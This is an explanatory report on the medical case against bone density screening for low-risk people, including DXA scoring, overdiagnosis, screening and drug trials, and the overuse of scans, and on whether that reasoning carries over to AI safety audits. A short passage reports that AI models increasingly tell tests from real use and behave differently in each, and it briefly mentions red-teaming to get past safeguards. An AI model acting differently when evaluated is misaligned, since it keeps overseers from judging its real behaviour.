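# Screening and overdiagnosis: whether the case against bone density tests for low-risk people applies to AI safety audits

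## What do a bone density test and an AI safety audit try to find?

In osteoporosis, bones lose mass and their inner structure deteriorates, which makes them easier to break. The disease causes no symptoms before the first fracture. The spine, hip and wrist break most often. A fall from standing height can be enough to cause a break, which doctors then call a fragility fracture. Hip fractures do the most damage. Only 40% to 60% of people who break a hip regain their earlier mobility and ability to manage daily life, according to *Osteoporosis to Prevent Fractures* (2025), a statement from the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that weighs the benefits and harms of preventive care.

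Several drugs lower the risk of fracture, so doctors have a reason to look for weak bone before it breaks. The standard tool is dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a low-dose X-ray scan that measures bone mineral density. Screening means scanning people who show no sign of weak bone. Several medical bodies advise against screening people without risk factors, because it has not been shown to help them and leads some to treatment they do not need. Safety evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) are expensive, so developers and regulators have to decide which systems to evaluate. Whether the medical reasoning can help them decide depends first on what each kind of test finds.

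### From an X-ray to a T-score

During a bone density test, the patient lies on her back for up to ten minutes while a source below the table sends X-rays of two energies through her lower spine and hip. A detector above her records how much of each beam gets through. Bone and soft tissue weaken the two beams in different proportions, so software can use the two measurements at each point in the image to calculate how much of each tissue is there. It then discards the soft tissue figure. The online medical reference StatPearls puts the radiation dose at roughly the level of natural background.

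Because the image is flat, the result is a mass per area, in grams per square centimetre, and not a true density by volume. A large bone therefore reads as denser than a small one of the same material. Slart, Punda and colleagues (2024), in *Updated practice guideline for dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA)*, warn that the scan can understate density in short adults and overstate it in tall ones. Scanners from different manufacturers also give different readings for the same person. The T-score gets round this second difficulty by setting each patient against young women measured on the same make of machine:

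T-score = (patient's density − average density of young women) ÷ standard deviation among young women

A T-score of −2 means a bone density two standard deviations below the average for young adults. For the hip, the guideline recommends comparing everybody with white women aged 20 to 29 from a US health survey. Clinicians accept this comparison even for a 75-year-old man, as Binney explains in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* (2022), because men and women with the same bone density have about the same risk of fracture. With a separate male reference group, men would be diagnosed at a lower risk than women. Clinicians reject a comparison with people of the patient's own age because most old people have lost bone and face a raised risk of fracture, so an age-matched average would make a high risk look normal.

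Slart and colleagues give a sample report on a 66-year-old woman who smokes. She scores −0.8 at the lower spine, −1.1 at the whole hip and −1.5 at the femoral neck, the narrow part of the thigh bone just below the hip joint. The lowest score determines the classification, so hers is "osteopenia", or low bone mass.

Bone density readings are inexact, so each clinic should measure its own error by scanning a sample of patients two or three times. Staff should treat a change between two scans as real only if it is at least 2.77 times that error. The guideline accepts a threshold of up to 5.0% at the hip and 5.3% at the spine. Arthritis and collapsed vertebrae raise the reading at the spine, so a fragile spine can look healthy on a scan.

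### How a risk factor became a diagnosis

Until the late 1980s, doctors diagnosed osteoporosis after a bone had broken, according to *Overdiagnosis of bone fragility in the quest to prevent hip fracture* (Järvinen, Michaëlsson and colleagues, 2015). DXA scans let them measure bone density years earlier, but they did not agree on how low was too low. Several international conferences around 1990 failed to settle the question. A World Health Organization (WHO) group met in 1992, and its 1994 report set the definitions still in use. A T-score of −1 or higher is normal, between −1 and −2.5 is osteopenia, and −2.5 or lower is osteoporosis.

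The −2.5 cutoff for osteoporosis does not mark a biological change in bone. Binney describes an alternative that the WHO group considered, a "fracture threshold" set two standard deviations above the average density of patients who had already broken a bone. Everyone below it would be classed as osteoporotic. But people who fracture and people who do not overlap widely in density, and an older person is more likely to fracture than a younger one with the same reading. Risk also rises smoothly, roughly doubling with each standard deviation of bone lost. The group chose −2.5 as a compromise. It classed about 30% of postmenopausal women as osteoporotic, which was close to the share who would have a fragility fracture in their lifetime.

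The two groups were about the same size but overlapped only partly. *Updates on the Role of DXA in the Evaluation and Monitoring* (Anupama, Lim and Bolster, 2025) cites a study of 149,524 white postmenopausal women. Those with T-scores of −2.5 or below had the highest fracture rate but only 18% of the osteoporotic fractures and 26% of the hip fractures, because far more women were above that line. Many women below the line never break a bone.

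Bone density can be scored as a predictor of fractures by how often a person who later breaks a bone had lower density than a person who does not, when both are picked at random. A useless measure would score 0.5 and a perfect one would score 1. In the studies that the US Preventive Services Task Force reviewed, density scored between 0.60 and 0.80 for major fractures (hip, spine, wrist or shoulder) and between 0.64 and 0.86 for hip fractures alone. Density is therefore useful for estimating a group's risk but rather weak for predicting which of its members will break a bone.

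So the 1994 definition gave a risk factor the name of a disease. The WHO group did insist on distinguishing risk assessment from diagnosis, but it also wrote that falling below its bone density threshold implied that women "should be offered intervention". Nearly all trials of bone-strengthening drugs used DXA to decide who could take part, and drug regulators based their rules on the definition.

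Specialists still disagree about whether osteoporosis should be defined by bone density. Kanis, McCloskey and colleagues (2022), in *Intervention thresholds and diagnostic thresholds in the management of osteoporosis*, call the definition a triumph and compare it to that of high blood pressure, which doctors diagnose without waiting for a stroke. The comparison is a fair reply to the complaint that many people with the diagnosis never fracture, since many people with high blood pressure never have a stroke. It is a weaker reply to the complaint that many people who fracture never had the diagnosis. Reid and Bolland (2026), in *Management of postmenopausal osteoporosis*, point out that 80% of postmenopausal women who fracture do not meet the definition, and that patients are reluctant to take drugs for osteoporosis just after hearing they do not have it. They would diagnose osteoporosis from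 a person's calculated risk of fracture, whereas Kanis and colleagues would keep the density threshold for diagnosis and use risk to decide who gets treatment. WHO opened a consultation in 2025 on whether its definition is still suitable, and Reid and Bolland described the reappraisal as under way in February 2026.

The calculated risk in these arguments usually comes from FRAX, a calculator that a team at the University of Sheffield developed in the late 2000s. A doctor enters the patient's age, sex, height and weight, along with risk factors such as earlier fractures, a parent's broken hip, smoking, alcohol, steroid use and rheumatoid arthritis. With or without a density reading, FRAX estimates the chance of a hip fracture, and of any major osteoporotic fracture, over the next ten years. For a white American woman of 65 with a body mass index of 25 and no risk factors, it gives 1.3% for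 a hip fracture and 9.3% for any major fracture.

FRAX mostly adds age and history, which DXA doesn't measure. The Task Force found that FRAX alone and density alone predict fractures about equally well, and that the two together do better than either. The gain is modest. In the reviews the Task Force examined, adding density to FRAX raised the score for major fractures in women from 0.65–0.67 to 0.67–0.71, on the scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. FRAX is also crude in places. It records smoking and steroid use only as yes or no, whatever the dose, and its standard version leaves out falls.

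FRAX matters most for people in the middle band. A leading US foundation for bone health recommends drugs for anyone who scores −2.5 or below, and for people with osteopenia if FRAX gives them at least a 20% chance of a major fracture or a 3% chance of a hip fracture. The 66-year-old in the specimen report has chances of 15% and 1.5%, so she would not qualify for drugs under that rule.

### What a flag is worth

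Four terms describe how a test performs. Prevalence is the share of a group that has the problem before anyone tests them. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the problem whom it correctly clears. A patient with a bad result wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that the result is right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real, and it depends on all of the other three:

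positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

DXA is a poor example because its reading defines osteoporosis, which leaves no independent standard to check it against. A better example is a hypothetical cheaper test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, measured against a careful DXA scan. The Task Force reports that in the US, osteoporosis affects 27.1% of women aged 65 and over, 13.1% of women aged 50 to 64, and 3.3% of men aged 50 to 64. Here is how the hypothetical test would classify 10,000 people from each group.

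| Group | Have osteoporosis | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed cases | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 65 and over | 2,710 | 2,439 | 729 | 271 | 77% |
| Women 50 to 64 | 1,310 | 1,179 | 869 | 131 | 58% |
| Men 50 to 64 | 330 | 297 | 967 | 33 | 23% |

The test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in every row. A flag is probably right for an older woman and probably wrong for a man in his fifties, because a much larger share of the men are healthy and can be flagged by mistake. To make a flag as reliable for the men as for the older women, the test's makers would have to raise its specificity to about 99% while keeping its sensitivity at 90%. Testing only people at higher risk, such as the older women, makes flags that reliable without changing the test.

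A clear result is also less useful in the low-risk group, where the chance of having osteoporosis is already small. It lowers a man's chance from 3.3% to 0.4%. For a woman of 65 or over, it lowers the chance from 27.1% to about 4%.

### False positives, overdiagnosis and overtreatment

Arguments about screening often confuse three different bad outcomes, and "false positive" is the most ambiguous of their names. With DXA, it could mean that the measurement was wrong, or that the measurement was right but the person never broke a bone. Here it means only that the measurement was wrong, so the test flagged a problem that was absent. For DXA, that problem is a T-score of −2.5 or lower.

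*Quality assessment in bone densitometry* (Xu, Gabriel and James, 2024) describes a 60-year-old woman whose follow-up scan gave her left hip a score of −2.7, which is osteoporosis. The technologist had misplaced the box that marks the part of the image for the software to analyse. Correcting its position on the same scan changed the score to −2.0, which is osteopenia. Some months earlier, a similar mistake had given the same hip a score of −6.8, and a repeat scan a month later gave −1.7. The −6.8 was extreme enough to prompt an investigation. An error that moves a score from −2.0 to −2.7 is much easier to overlook, but it still changes the diagnosis.

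Overdiagnosis is a correct finding of a condition or risk that would never have caused harm. One example is a woman who has a T-score of −2.7 and dies at 90 without ever breaking a bone. Her scan was accurate, and a better scanner or a better-trained technologist would have given her the same diagnosis. Her doctor could not have known at the time that she would never have a fracture. If she took a drug for ten years, nobody can tell whether it prevented a fracture or she would not have had one anyway, so researchers have to estimate overdiagnosis across whole groups.

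One can say that this woman learned something true, because her risk was raised, and a warning isn't mistaken just because the bad outcome never came. The comparison with blood pressure rests on similar reasoning. Järvinen and colleagues answer that the label itself burdens the people who carry it, and that new ways of predicting fractures have at least doubled the number of candidates for drugs. Both points can be true, and how much weight each deserves depends on what happens to people after the diagnosis.

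Overtreatment is treatment given to someone who could not benefit from it, or whose likely benefit is smaller than the harm. The drugs prescribed for low bone density can upset the stomach and, more rarely, cause unusual fractures of the thigh bone or the death of bone tissue in the jaw. A false positive or an overdiagnosis may lead to overtreatment, but a patient who declines the prescription is left only with the worry. A patient who is correctly diagnosed and would have broken a bone is also overtreated if the side effects are likely to do her more harm than the fracture.

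### What an AI safety audit looks for

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the main methods. Some evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, such as the knowledge to help a novice make a biological weapon or the skill to help with a cyberattack. Others look for harmful tendencies, meaning what a model does when it has the opportunity. These tendencies are hard to test for because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two. Evaluators also look for weaknesses in safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and access limits meant to keep a capable model from doing damage. They often use red-teaming, in which people or automated systems try to get past these protections.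 A safety audit is broader than an evaluation. It examines the system together with its developer's safeguards and procedures, and it may include many evaluations. Outsiders often carry it out.

Companies and governments rely partly on such results when they decide whether and how to release a model. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, with measures such as restricting access if a model reaches a given level of capability. Much like a T-score of −2.5, that level marks a risk factor, and whether harm follows depends on who uses the model and what obstacles they face. Developers have also acted without a positive finding. Several released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The medical equivalent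 would be to prescribe treatment whenever a scan could not rule out weak bone. Bengio and colleagues also caution that a search that finds nothing does not show that the risk is low, since red teams frequently miss faults, especially when they have little access or few resources.

Doctors who advise against scanning low-risk people point to how rare the condition is among them, how little good the test would do, and how treatment affects those who did not need it. Can we use the same reasoning to decide which AI systems should undergo an expensive safety evaluation? No published work appears to make this exact comparison, so the argument has to draw on two literatures that developed separately. The answer depends on how common dangerous capabilities are among the systems being considered for testing, how often the tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm, the consequences of a false alarm,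 and who is harmed if a dangerous system goes untested.

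## Who is advised to have a bone density test, and on what evidence?

US and Canadian guidelines both recommend that doctors offer some form of screening to women aged 65 and over. They differ on men and younger women, the groups in which researchers have hardly tested screening.

The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening all women aged 65 and over, and younger postmenopausal women at increased risk. It judges the benefit to be moderate in both groups. It makes no recommendation for or against screening younger women without risk factors. For men, it found too little evidence to say whether screening does more good than harm. The advice covers adults aged 40 and over who have never been diagnosed with osteoporosis or had a fragility fracture. It does not cover people whose bone loss comes from another disease or from drugs such as steroids.

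The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) advises its members not to order bone density scans for women under 65 or men under 70 who have no risk factors. Medical Xpress (2013) listed this among the AAFP's five main entries in Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies name common tests and treatments that patients often don't need. The AAFP's one-line published reason is that scans are cost-effective in older patients but not in younger ones at low risk. The age limits match those of the Bone Health and Osteoporosis Foundation, an American charity that the AAFP names as a source. The foundation recommends scans for all women from 65 and all men from 70.

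The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care goes further than its American counterpart. Its guideline, *Recommendations on screening for primary prevention of fragility fractures* (Thériault, Limburg and colleagues, 2023), recommends against screening any woman aged 40 to 64 or any man aged 40 or older, with or without risk factors. The panel calls this a strong recommendation and rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. The guideline also lists other bodies' positions, which vary widely. In 2019 the UK National Screening Committee recommended against screening any postmenopausal women, including the older women whom the North American panels would screen.

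| Body | Women 65 and over | Younger women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Preventive Services Task Force, 2025 | Screen | Screen after menopause if at increased risk; no verdict on the rest | Evidence insufficient |
| Canadian Task Force, 2023 | Calculate risk first, then scan those considering drugs | Strongly against, ages 40 to 64 | Strongly against, from 40 |
| AAFP | Follows the US panel's 2018 advice | Against scans if no risk factors | Against scans under 70 if no risk factors |
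| Bone Health and Osteoporosis Foundation, 2022 | Scan | Scan after menopause, depending on risk | Scan from 70; from 50 depending on risk |
| UK National Screening Committee, 2019 | Against | Against after menopause | – |

### Why the two panels disagree about men

The American and Canadian panels had almost the same, very limited evidence on men. The US Task Force found no study of screening in men and only one sizeable trial of a bone drug in them. In that trial, 1,199 men with low bone density received either zoledronic acid, which slows the breakdown of bone, or a placebo. X-rays showed new spinal fractures in 1.5% of the treated men and 4.6% of those given the placebo. Fractures elsewhere were too few to show a difference. The Canadian reviewers found one study of screening that included men, but its results were too uncertain to establish a benefit.

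The US panel judges a service only on whether it does more good than harm, without considering cost. If it cannot tell, it issues an "I statement", for "insufficient". During public consultation, some people asked it to recommend screening for men. The panel replied that its statement on men was a call for research, not a recommendation against screening, and that until there was evidence, each man should decide with his doctor. One reason for that research is that men's death rate rises more than women's after a fracture, although men break bones less often.

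The Canadian panel puts the burden of proof on those who favour screening. Its grading system normally requires strong evidence for a strong recommendation, but Thériault and colleagues explain that the panel may advise strongly against a new service if nobody has shown that it helps and it is certain to harm some patients or use up scarce resources. The panel's evidence of harm was of only low to moderate certainty. The most certain part of its case was that screening would use doctors' time and scanners, and they write that the panel places "a high value on not expending system-wide resources" on care with no established benefit. The strong recommendation therefore reflects the panel's confidence that Canada should not run such a programme, even though the panel has not shown that screening is bad for men.

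The panels also disagree about how much they may infer from indirect evidence. No trial has shown that screening women under 65 with risk factors prevents fractures. The US panel recommends it anyway, reasoning that a scan can find low bone density in these women and that drugs reduce fractures in women who have it. It doesn't extend this reasoning to men because there is so little evidence on how well the drugs work for them. The Canadian panel is warier of such reasoning, and its rules allow a strong recommendation against a service if the case for its benefit depends on speculation about how pieces of uncertain evidence connect.

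Cost also explains why the AAFP can give firmer advice than the US panel, whose evidence it largely follows. The US panel considers only health, so it has to leave open whether an unproven scan is worthwhile. The AAFP also considers cost, and an unproven scan looks like a poor use of money. Neither the AAFP's statement on cost-effectiveness nor the Canadian panel's appeal to resources proves that scanning low-risk people makes them worse off, and there is little direct evidence on that question.

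### Risk factors first, scan second

Both panels recommend estimating some people's risk before scanning them, but they differ on which people. The US panel allows doctors to scan women aged 65 or older without this step. For younger postmenopausal women, it suggests that the doctor first look for risk factors such as low body weight, a parent's broken hip, smoking or heavy drinking. If a woman has at least one, the doctor then uses a scoring tool to decide whether a scan is worthwhile.

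One such tool is the Osteoporosis Self-assessment Tool, or OST, which needs only two facts about the patient:

OST score = 0.2 × (weight in kilograms − age in years)

An OST score below 2 commonly counts as increased risk. Another tool, the Osteoporosis Risk Assessment Instrument (ORAI), adds points for age, low weight and not taking oestrogen, and the usual cutoff is 9 points. A 60-year-old woman who smokes, weighs 60 kg and does not take oestrogen scores 0 on OST and 10 on ORAI, so both scores support a scan. If she weighed 75 kg, she would score 3 and 7, and neither score would support one. Smoking is a reason to calculate her risk, but neither tool includes it in the score.

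Doctors can use FRAX instead, but they have to decide for themselves which results count as "increased risk" because the panel no longer gives a fixed cutoff. *What Is New in Osteoporosis Screening and Fracture Prevention?* (Lin, 2025) describes the change. The panel's 2018 guidance defined increased risk as a FRAX result at least as high as that of an average 65-year-old white woman. The 2025 guidance mentions that figure only for context, partly because FRAX without a density reading predicts poorly in younger women.

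The Canadian panel recommends screening in two steps, and only for women of 65 and over. The doctor first uses the FRAX calculator, without a density reading, to estimate the patient's risk of a major fracture, and discusses with her that risk and the benefits and side effects of drugs. The doctor orders a scan only if she is considering treatment, and then adds her T-score to FRAX for a better estimate. If a woman would refuse the drugs regardless of her T-score, she avoids a scan that could not affect her care. The panel had found that women were keen to be screened but often reluctant to take a drug once they knew how much it would help.

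Some women would get a scan in the United States but not in Canada. Choosing Wisely Canada, the Canadian branch of the campaign, gives the example of a 67-year-old non-smoker of healthy weight who sees her doctor about a rash. She has no history of falls or fractures, but the doctor has time to spare and orders a scan because of her age. Choosing Wisely Canada considers this a mistake, and estimates that it would take up seven working days a year at a ten-clinician practice. Under the American recommendation, the doctor would be right to offer the scan. The two countries also differ on a 60-year-old smoker whose mother broke a hip, who is younger but has risk factors. The US panel would have her doctor estimate her risk, while the Canadian panel asks doctors to stay alert to changes in her health but not to screen her.

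### What the screening trials found

The evidence for screening older women comes mainly from three European trials, SCOOP, ROSE and SOS, which compared women invited to screening with women who received their usual care. In SCOOP, the simplest of the three, researchers wrote to women aged 70 to 85 on the lists of family doctors in seven regions of England. About a third of those eligible agreed to take part and filled in a questionnaire on their risk factors. The researchers then divided these women at random into two groups. In the screening group, they used the answers to calculate each woman's chance of a hip fracture, invited those above a limit set for their age to a DXA scan, and recalculated their risk with the result. They told 898 women, 14% of the group, that they were at high risk and should see their doctor about treatment. In the other group, they told doctors only that their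 patient was in a study.

Over five years, 2.6% of the women in the screening group (164 women) broke a hip, compared with 3.5% of the others (218 women). The difference in all fractures linked to osteoporosis was small enough to be due to chance.

ROSE and SOS chose women for a scan differently than SCOOP did, as Gates, Pillay and colleagues (2023) describe in *Screening for the primary prevention of fragility fractures among adults*, the review behind the Canadian guideline.

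| | SCOOP | ROSE | SOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | England | Denmark | Netherlands |
| Women in the trial | 12,483 | 34,229 | 11,032 |
| Ages | 70 to 85 | 65 to 80 | 65 to 90 |
| Who was offered a scan | Women above an age-based limit for hip fracture risk | Women with at least a 15% risk of major fracture | Everyone in the screening group; all had a risk factor |
| Share of screening group above the treatment threshold | 14% | 7% | 25% |
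| Took bone drugs, screening group and comparison group | 24% and 16% | 23% and 18% | 21% and 5% |

The US Preventive Services Task Force reviewers pooled the three trials, with data on 42,009 women. Women in the screening groups broke a hip 83% as often as the others (relative risk 0.83, plausible range 0.73 to 0.93). Screening prevented about 5 hip fractures and about 6 major fractures of any kind for every 1,000 women over roughly four to five years. It had no detectable effect on how many women died.

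This effect is small for an individual, since about 200 women have to enter a screening programme for one to avoid a broken hip. It may underestimate what screening can do, because many women in the screening groups never had the scan or never took the drugs, and some in the comparison groups got both from their own doctors. In ROSE, a quarter of the comparison group had a DXA scan during the trial. The reviewers think the pooled figures are probably at the lower end of what screening could achieve if people followed through with scans and treatment, though they may be close to what a health service would achieve in practice.

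But the pooled result, from 42,009 women, leaves out many whom the researchers tried to screen. In ROSE, they assigned women to groups before posting the questionnaires, and the pooled result counts only the 54% of each group who completed them. When Gates and colleagues counted all 34,229 women in ROSE, they found just 0.3 fewer hip fractures per 1,000, with a range from 4.2 fewer to 3.9 more.

Much of the gap between these results may be due to dilution by women who were invited but not screened. If screening prevents 5 hip fractures per 1,000 among women who answer the letter and none among those who ignore it, the figure for the whole group should be about 3 per 1,000. The ROSE range includes both 3 and zero. The pooled figure is therefore more relevant to a woman deciding whether to accept an invitation, while an official deciding whether to send the letters needs the figure for everyone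 who would receive one. So far, there is little evidence of a benefit across that whole group.

The women in these trials also had a high risk of hip fracture, averaging 6.7% over ten years in ROSE, 8.5% in SCOOP and 11.6% in SOS. The FRAX estimate for a 65-year-old white American woman without risk factors is 1.3%. The US panel's advice to screen every woman from 65 therefore covers many whose risk is a fraction of that in the trials, and its reviewers say it is unclear whether the results apply to these lower-risk women.

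Gates and colleagues found only two studies of low-risk people, neither of which the US reviewers included. In one, the only trial in women aged 45 to 54, researchers divided 4,800 British women into two equal groups and invited one group for a DXA scan without first calculating anyone's risk. They offered treatment to women whose density fell in the lowest quarter of the first 1,000 scanned, a rule that selects a quarter of women however healthy the population is. About nine years later, 69% of the screened women had used a bone drug for more than three months, as had 59% of the comparison group. These figures included hormone replacement therapy, which many women take for menopausal symptoms. Because the difference in treatment was so small and few fractures were expected at that age, the trial had little chance of detecting a benefit. Gates and colleagues rated its evidence on fractures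 as very uncertain.

The other study compared 1,422 Americans aged 65 and over who were offered scans with 1,685 who were not. It is the only screening study in the review that included men. Its organisers did not assign people at random, so differences between the groups could have affected the result.

### Did screening help the women at lowest risk?

If screening works by finding people who need treatment, it should help those at highest risk most. McCloskey, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this in a second analysis of SCOOP, *Management of Patients With High Baseline Hip Fracture Risk by FRAX*, which related the effect of screening to each woman's FRAX score at the start of the trial. They report a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of hip fractures in the two groups over time. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.67 means the rate was a third lower with screening.

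| Position in the trial | Ten-year chance of hip fracture at the start | Hazard ratio (95% range) | Hip fractures prevented per 1,000 women over ten years, if the ratio held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2.6% | 0.93 (0.71 to 1.23) | 2 |
| Median | 6.3% | 0.85 (0.68 to 1.08) | 9 |
| 75th percentile | 10.5% | 0.77 (0.63 to 0.95) | 24 |
| 90th percentile | 16.8% | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.84) | 55 |

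The last column multiplies each starting risk by the reduction beside it, and is not a result of the five-year trial. High-risk women benefit more both because they have more fractures to prevent and because screening prevents a larger share of them. On these figures, 1,000 women at the 90th percentile would avoid more than 25 times as many hip fractures as 1,000 women at the 10th.

The pattern seems to support the AAFP's advice, but SCOOP could not show what happens when doctors scan low-risk women, because it was designed not to scan them. A woman whose questionnaire put her at low risk got a letter telling her so, which would be expected to produce a ratio close to 1 in that group. McCloskey and colleagues point out that if fractures had fallen equally at every level of risk, something other than treatment would probably have been responsible. The analysis is good evidence that treatment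 caused the benefit and that calculating risk first directed treatment to women who could benefit from it. It cannot show whether scans would have found fragile bones in some of the women who got the letter.

Results for smaller groups within the trial also need caution, because researchers looked at seven risk factors and chance alone can produce a difference or two among that many. Screening seemed to work especially well for women with an earlier fracture or a parent who had broken a hip, which makes sense because these were common reasons for a high score. It also seemed to help non-smokers but not smokers, and nobody has a convincing explanation for that.

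### A drug trial in women without osteoporosis

All of this advice assumes that doctors should treat people whose risk is already high. "At the moment, our strategy to prevent fractures is to wait," Mark Bolland, who led a trial of earlier treatment in New Zealand, said in the University of Auckland's *Study offers hope for osteoporosis prevention*. Doctors had long thought about treating women soon after menopause, before they lost much bone, but few people in their fifties would take a pill every day for decades to prevent a fracture that might never happen. Zoledronate made early treatment practical because doctors give it by drip, usually every 12 to 18 months, and earlier work had suggested that a single dose lasts much longer.

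The trial ran from 2012 to 2023. The researchers picked women aged 50 to 60 at random from the electoral roll and recruited 1,054 who did not have osteoporosis (T-scores between 0 and −2.5). They excluded anyone previously diagnosed with a spine or hip fracture. The average T-score was about −0.5, well within the normal range. One third received zoledronate at the start and again after five years, one third received zoledronate and then a placebo, and one third received a placebo both times. Neither the women nor their doctors knew who was receiving which treatment.

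A radiologist compared X-rays of each woman's spine from the start, middle and end of the trial, and counted a new fracture when a vertebra had lost at least a fifth of its height. After ten years, new vertebral fractures had occurred in 6.3% of the women who had two infusions, 6.6% of those who had one and 11.1% of those on placebo. Doctors would have to treat about 21 or 22 women to prevent one such fracture. According to Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, a difference as large as the one for two infusions would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the drug had no effect. For a single infusion the figure was 8%, above the usual 5% cutoff, although the two treated groups had similar fracture rates.

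These fractures differ from the broken hips in the screening trials because an X-ray can reveal a collapsed vertebra that the patient never noticed. But fractures of all kinds also fell, by 30% with two infusions and 23% with one, and most of those fractures were painful enough for women to report them.

*Antifracture Efficacy of 5- or 10-Yearly Zoledronate in Women* (Bolland, Nisa and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at who benefited. Almost all of the reduction in spinal fractures came in the second five years, when treated women had nearly 60% fewer. The proportional benefit seemed to be as large in women with higher bone density as in those with lower density, though a trial of 1,054 people can easily miss a difference between such subgroups.

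This trial tested a treatment, not screening. Every woman had a DXA scan before she could join, and the researchers then assigned drugs at random, not by scan result. To test screening, they would have had to offer scans to some women and not to others, treat according to the results, and count fractures in both groups. The trial therefore gives doctors no reason to start scanning women in their fifties. Bolland and colleagues suggest that it may instead be a reason to skip the scan, because if the drug works whatever a woman's bone density, and she wants it, the scan cannot change the decision.

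The authors also give the counterargument that a woman of 55 with bone density well above average has such a low lifetime risk of fracture that treating her would probably be poor value, and only a scan would identify her. The trial can't settle this because it excluded women with T-scores above 0.

The trial calls into question the assumption that low-risk people have little to gain from drugs. Women who would not qualify for treatment under most guidelines took a drug once or twice in ten years and had fewer fractures, and the researchers found no important safety problems. "Low risk" had meant low risk over the next few years, but the benefit took more than five years to appear. A panel that considered only four or five years of outcomes, the period the screening trials covered, would have missed it.

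The advice stands for now, and Brett, an American primary care physician who reviewed the trial for colleagues, expects no immediate change in practice because doctors don't usually screen women under 65 without risk factors or treat those with normal density. Bolland's team is following the women for up to 20 years and testing the drug in previously untreated women in their sixties. Lin points out that nobody yet knows how the benefits and costs of treating women early, whatever their bone density, compare with those of assessing their risk and treating only those at high risk.

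## What happens when low-risk people are tested?

The one trial that scanned women aged 45 to 54 did not report how many of them qualified for treatment or how many had side effects from it. We therefore have to combine studies of each step to follow a low-risk person from a scan to a diagnosis, a prescription and any harm. The best evidence on scans and prescriptions comes from one health system in California, and the evidence on harm comes mostly from older women.

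### Who gets a scan

In *Underuse and Overuse of Osteoporosis Screening in a Regional Health System*, Amarnath, Franks and colleagues (2015) followed 50,995 women aged 40 to 85 at 13 clinics run by the University of California, Davis (UC Davis). None had a record of an earlier scan, an osteoporosis diagnosis or a bone drug. The researchers used records from 2006 to 2012, covering an average of 4.4 years per woman, to estimate how many women in each group would have a first scan within three, five and seven years.

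| Age at the start | Recorded risk factors | Scan within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 59 | None | 18.4% | 34.3% | 45.5% |
| 50 to 59 | At least one | 21.3% | 39.4% | 52.5% |
| 60 to 64 | None | 24.9% | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| 60 to 64 | At least one | 27.0% | 43.3% | 58.8% |
| 65 to 74 | With or without | 27.3% | 45.3% | 57.8% |
| 75 and over | With or without | 20.1% | 34.1% | 42.7% |

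Women in their early sixties were about equally likely to have a bone density scan whether or not they had a risk factor. Women aged 75 and over, who have the most hip fractures, were slightly less likely to be scanned within seven years than women in their fifties without risk factors.

The seven-year figures exaggerate the overuse because the table sorts women by their age at the start. Everyone who began at 60 to 64 turned 65 within five years, after which the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended a scan. The five-year figure for women in their fifties avoids this problem, because none of them had turned 65 by then. About a third of the women in this group with no recorded risk factor had a scan that the Task Force did not recommend. Some of them probably had a good reason, because the researchers' list of risk factors left out smoking and a parent's broken hip. But the records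 may have missed scans at other clinics, which would make the true figure higher.

Risk had little to do with who got a scan. After adjustment for age and other differences, women with at least one risk factor were 26% more likely to have a scan than women with none. Women who had a mammogram in the same year were more than three times as likely to have a bone scan as women who did not. Doctors may order both tests at the same check-up, or women who accept one may be more willing to accept the other. Amarnath's team suspected that doctors proposed the scans in low-risk women more often than patients did.

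Low-risk people seem to get a smaller share of bone density scans in Switzerland than at UC Davis. *Appropriateness of bone density measurement in Switzerland* classed 26.4% of scans in 10,000 patients as potentially inappropriate, meaning that the patient was a woman under 65 or a man under 70 with no risk factor. Harding (2016) reported in *Overscreening, Overtreatment of Osteoporosis Common* that women under 65 with no risk factors had 60% of first scans at UC Davis.

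### From the scan to a prescription

Joshua Fenton, one of Amarnath's co-authors, led a second UC Davis study of what happened after the scan. It covered 6,150 women aged 40 to 85 who had a first scan between 2006 and 2011 and had never taken an osteoporosis drug. According to a summary by Bejaimal and Jiang (2016), *Osteoporosis may be over-treated with non-diagnostic DEXA scan results*, 1,912 of them (31%) started a drug in the year of the scan or the next. The 9% and 34% in the table below are calculated from the summary's other figures.

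| What the scan showed | Share of women scanned | Share of these women who started a drug | Share of all new prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis at a recommended site | 14% | 74% | 34% |
| Osteoporosis only at another site | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| Osteopenia or normal density | 53% | 9% | 16% |

66% of the women who started a drug did not have osteoporosis at a recommended site. The International Society for Clinical Densitometry, which sets standards for bone scans, recommends diagnosing osteoporosis from the hip and from a front or back image of the lower spine. UC Davis also reported T-scores for the forearm, a small area inside the hip, and the spine seen from the side. The more sites a clinic reports, the greater the chance that at least one score will fall below −2.5. Women who had osteoporosis only at one of these extra sites outnumbered those who had it at a recommended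 site by more than two to one.

These cases are the closest in the study to false positives, although the scanner may have measured every bone correctly. Doctors mistakenly applied the cutoff to a bone it was not meant for. Harding notes that UC Davis later dropped the sideways spine scores from its reports. That change could prevent many needless prescriptions without reducing the number of scans, so not all of this overtreatment comes from scanning the wrong people.

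The remaining prescriptions were not all mistakes either, because some women with osteopenia have other risk factors that raise their chance of a fracture enough to justify a drug. Anne Schafer, an endocrinologist who co-wrote an editorial on the study, told Reuters Health that the study did seem to show overtreatment of younger women without risk factors. She thought it could not show whether doctors had been wrong to treat older women with osteopenia and risk factors.

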